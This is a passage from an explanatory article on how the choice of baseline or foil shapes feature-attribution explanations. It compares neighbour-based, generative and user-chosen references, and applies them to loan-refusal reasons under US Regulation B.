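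The experiments used simulated applicants. Each applicant changed the few features that counted most against her, in the direction given by the signs, until the model's decision flipped. The experiments measured the size of the change as the total number of percentiles she had to move. On two loan datasets and one wine dataset, explanations based on the 100 nearest neighbours led to smaller changes more often than explanations based on the whole training set or on all cases with the other outcome.

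The use of neighbours may explain only part of the new method's advantage. The rival explanations had no signs of their own, so Albini and colleagues gave them one fixed direction per feature, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. The new method's directions were specific to each person. The comparison also included no rival that used a median row.

An explanation took between 0.6 and 2.6 milliseconds on average, so computation time is a minor concern, although it grows in proportion to the number of references. Instability is a bigger concern. The best number of neighbours ranged from 10 to 100 depending on the dataset, and two nearly identical applicants can have different neighbours and so get different explanations. The lender also can't compare explanations across applicants, as it could with a fixed baseline.

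### Foils from another class

When a model has several classes, the user may want a foil from a particular class. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. A round shape helps explain why a fruit isn't a banana, but explaining why it is an apple and not an orange requires colour.

Shih and colleagues argue that explaining the difference between the apple score and the orange score doesn't answer "why apple rather than orange?" if the baseline is a blank image. No image on the straight line from a blank image to an apple looks like an orange, so the orange score stays near zero throughout. The difference is then almost equal to the apple score, and the explanation answers only "why apple?"

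One method uses a baseline that the model assigns to the target class, that looks realistic, and that is as close as possible to the input. Real images rarely meet the last condition. If the target class is "orange", for example, even the nearest orange in the training set may be in a different position or under different light. The method therefore trains a generative adversarial network to convert each input into a similar member of the target class. In such a network, one part produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones.

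This replacement takes the most work, because it requires training a generator before explaining anything. The explanation also depends on which images the generator can produce. Shih and colleagues think the maps from an earlier method reflect its generator more than the classifier. To fix this, they use the classifier to classify each generated image during training. They report that without this step, the explanations fail a basic test, which requires them to change when the classifier's weights are scrambled.

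Sampling real cases is an easier way to get a foil from another class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains models that detect tumours in microscope slides. The models divide each slide into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. For a slide with a tumour, the baseline consists of patches from 30 slides without one.

Vu and colleagues first considered the usual defaults. They rejected zeros because an all-zero input may have an unintended meaning to the network, and they rejected the dataset mean because it often favours the largest class. The lender's average example has the same defect as the mean, since it is rejected, as most applicants are.

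But their results don't show that the opposite class makes a better baseline, because they used the same opposite-class baseline for both their new formula and integrated gradients. On a measure of how quickly the most important patches produce the right diagnosis, the new formula scored 0.950 with one classifier, compared with 0.891 for integrated gradients, and 0.965 with another, compared with 0.962. These differences come from the formula. The baseline also depends on which patches the software happens to draw, and one of their datasets covers three types of kidney cancer, where "the opposite class" doesn't identify a single foil.

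### Letting the user choose

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) gives users the most control. They choose the contrasting outcome, the features to hold fixed and how the other features may vary. Each set of choices defines a group of references. The method compares several groups and selects the one whose attributions lead to the action with the highest expected benefit, given the user's preferences and beliefs.

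Watson's credit example shows how poorly a default foil can fit the question. The model approves anyone with a predicted chance of success of at least 0.74, and the mean prediction is 0.70. For the 189 rejected applicants between those values, the attributions against the full dataset must add up to between 0 and 0.04. The attributions explain why these applicants scored slightly above average, but the applicants want to know why they were rejected.

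One applicant, whom Watson calls Ruth, has a predicted chance of 0.73. When she is compared with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics, the length of her loan gets −0.115 on a log-odds scale, and Watson concludes that she should consider a shorter loan. Her sex and marital status get zero, as intended. But the largest figure in her explanation is −0.168 for her age, which she can't change either, so the matching on age must have been loose.

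A patient's preferences alone can change the explanation. Two of Watson's hypothetical patients have identical medical data and the same predicted progression of diabetes, but one refuses to give up bread and the other bacon. The first patient's explanation assigns 94.9 to body mass index and 29.2 to blood pressure, while the second's assigns 42.6 to body mass index and 66.9 to blood pressure.

People might pick whichever foil gives the result they want. Watson replies that there may be no cases that fit a user's specification, and that if there are only a few, the estimates will be unstable, which a statistical test should expose. Watson also argues that users will find it harder to cheat if they have to state their choices.

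The first two replies don't help when there are plenty of cases to choose from, which leaves disclosure as the only real safeguard. If a lender doesn't want to admit that renting counts against people, it can compare rejected renters only with approved renters, and housing will get zero every time. A real lender would have thousands of approved renters to choose from.

Watson's own method may encourage the problem. In another example, a defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of a system that rated them high risk. Suing is worth 5 if the system is biased and −1 if it isn't, so its expected value is 2 at a 50% probability of bias and 3.2 at 70%. Watson treats the higher expected value as a reason to prefer the explanation that makes bias look more likely. But a foil can make bias look more likely without making the estimate more accurate, and a defendant who sues on that basis may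 lose.

Albini and colleagues make the more practical objection that Watson leaves open how to choose the references, how to update the expected benefits after seeing the attributions, and how to turn the attributions into changes. Most loan applicants couldn't supply a table of utilities, so somebody else would probably choose for them.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders already face a version of this choice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the stated reasons for a refusal to be specific and to "indicate the principal reason(s)" (as reproduced by BankersOnline). Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so the lender can't simply tell applicant 2 that 18 is less than 35.

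The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation appears in *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014). As lenders usually describe it, the interpretation lets them select the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below average. They can use the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the passing mark.

These comparisons can produce different reasons. Compared with all five applicants, applicant 2 has negative attributions for income (−18) and housing (−6.2). Compared with applicant 4, who scored 40 and is the only one who passed by a small margin, applicant 2 has a negative attribution only for income. If the lender used the two approved applicants, the attribution for housing would be negative again.

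Neither option is quite the average example, because both average the points that applicants received for each factor, not the applicants' underlying values. In a scorecard that adds up separate points for each factor, subtracting the average points of all applicants gives exactly the attributions against the whole table, by Merrick and Taly's averaging result. The average example gives the same attributions only if its points are average on every factor.

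According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule amending Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. It removes liability for disparate impact (policies that are neutral on paper but harm a protected group), narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. The NCLC, a consumer law centre, lists the same changes. KPMG (2026) describes a second rule, on small-business lending. None of these changes concerns how lenders select reasons for a refusal, so the two comparisons probably remain acceptable, but a lender should check the current commentary before relying on either.

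### When to keep the average example

The average example is still a sensible foil when the question is what makes a case unusual, as with the flagged bank payment. It also works well for staff who want to compare the many cases they review, and for early checks of a model, before anyone has a particular question. Using a single reference row takes a hundredth of the comparisons needed for a hundred rows.

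Privacy can be another reason to use medians and modes. Albini and colleagues argue that people can't interpret these attributions properly without access to the references. A lender can print a row of medians and modes without revealing much about anyone, but it can't send applicant 2 the records of her 100 nearest neighbours.

The lender should run the model on the average example before using it to explain a rejection. If the model rejects that example too, a comparison with applicants who narrowly passed will usually be more relevant.

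Whichever foil the lender uses, its explanation should disclose enough for a reader to dispute the comparison:

- For a single baseline, the value of every feature and the model's output for that row.
- For a group, how many cases it contains, how the lender selected them, their average output, and any feature whose attribution changes sign within the group.
- The data and date behind the baseline, including how the lender handled ties and missing values.
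- The question that the comparison answers, in plain words.
- Any other baselines that the lender tried, and whether they would have changed the main reasons.

For applicant 2, the lender could print her attributions relative to the two applicants it approved, along with all three scores. It should add that renting gets an attribution of zero if she is compared only with the approved applicant who also rents, and that an income of 47 would have been enough for approval if nothing else had changed.
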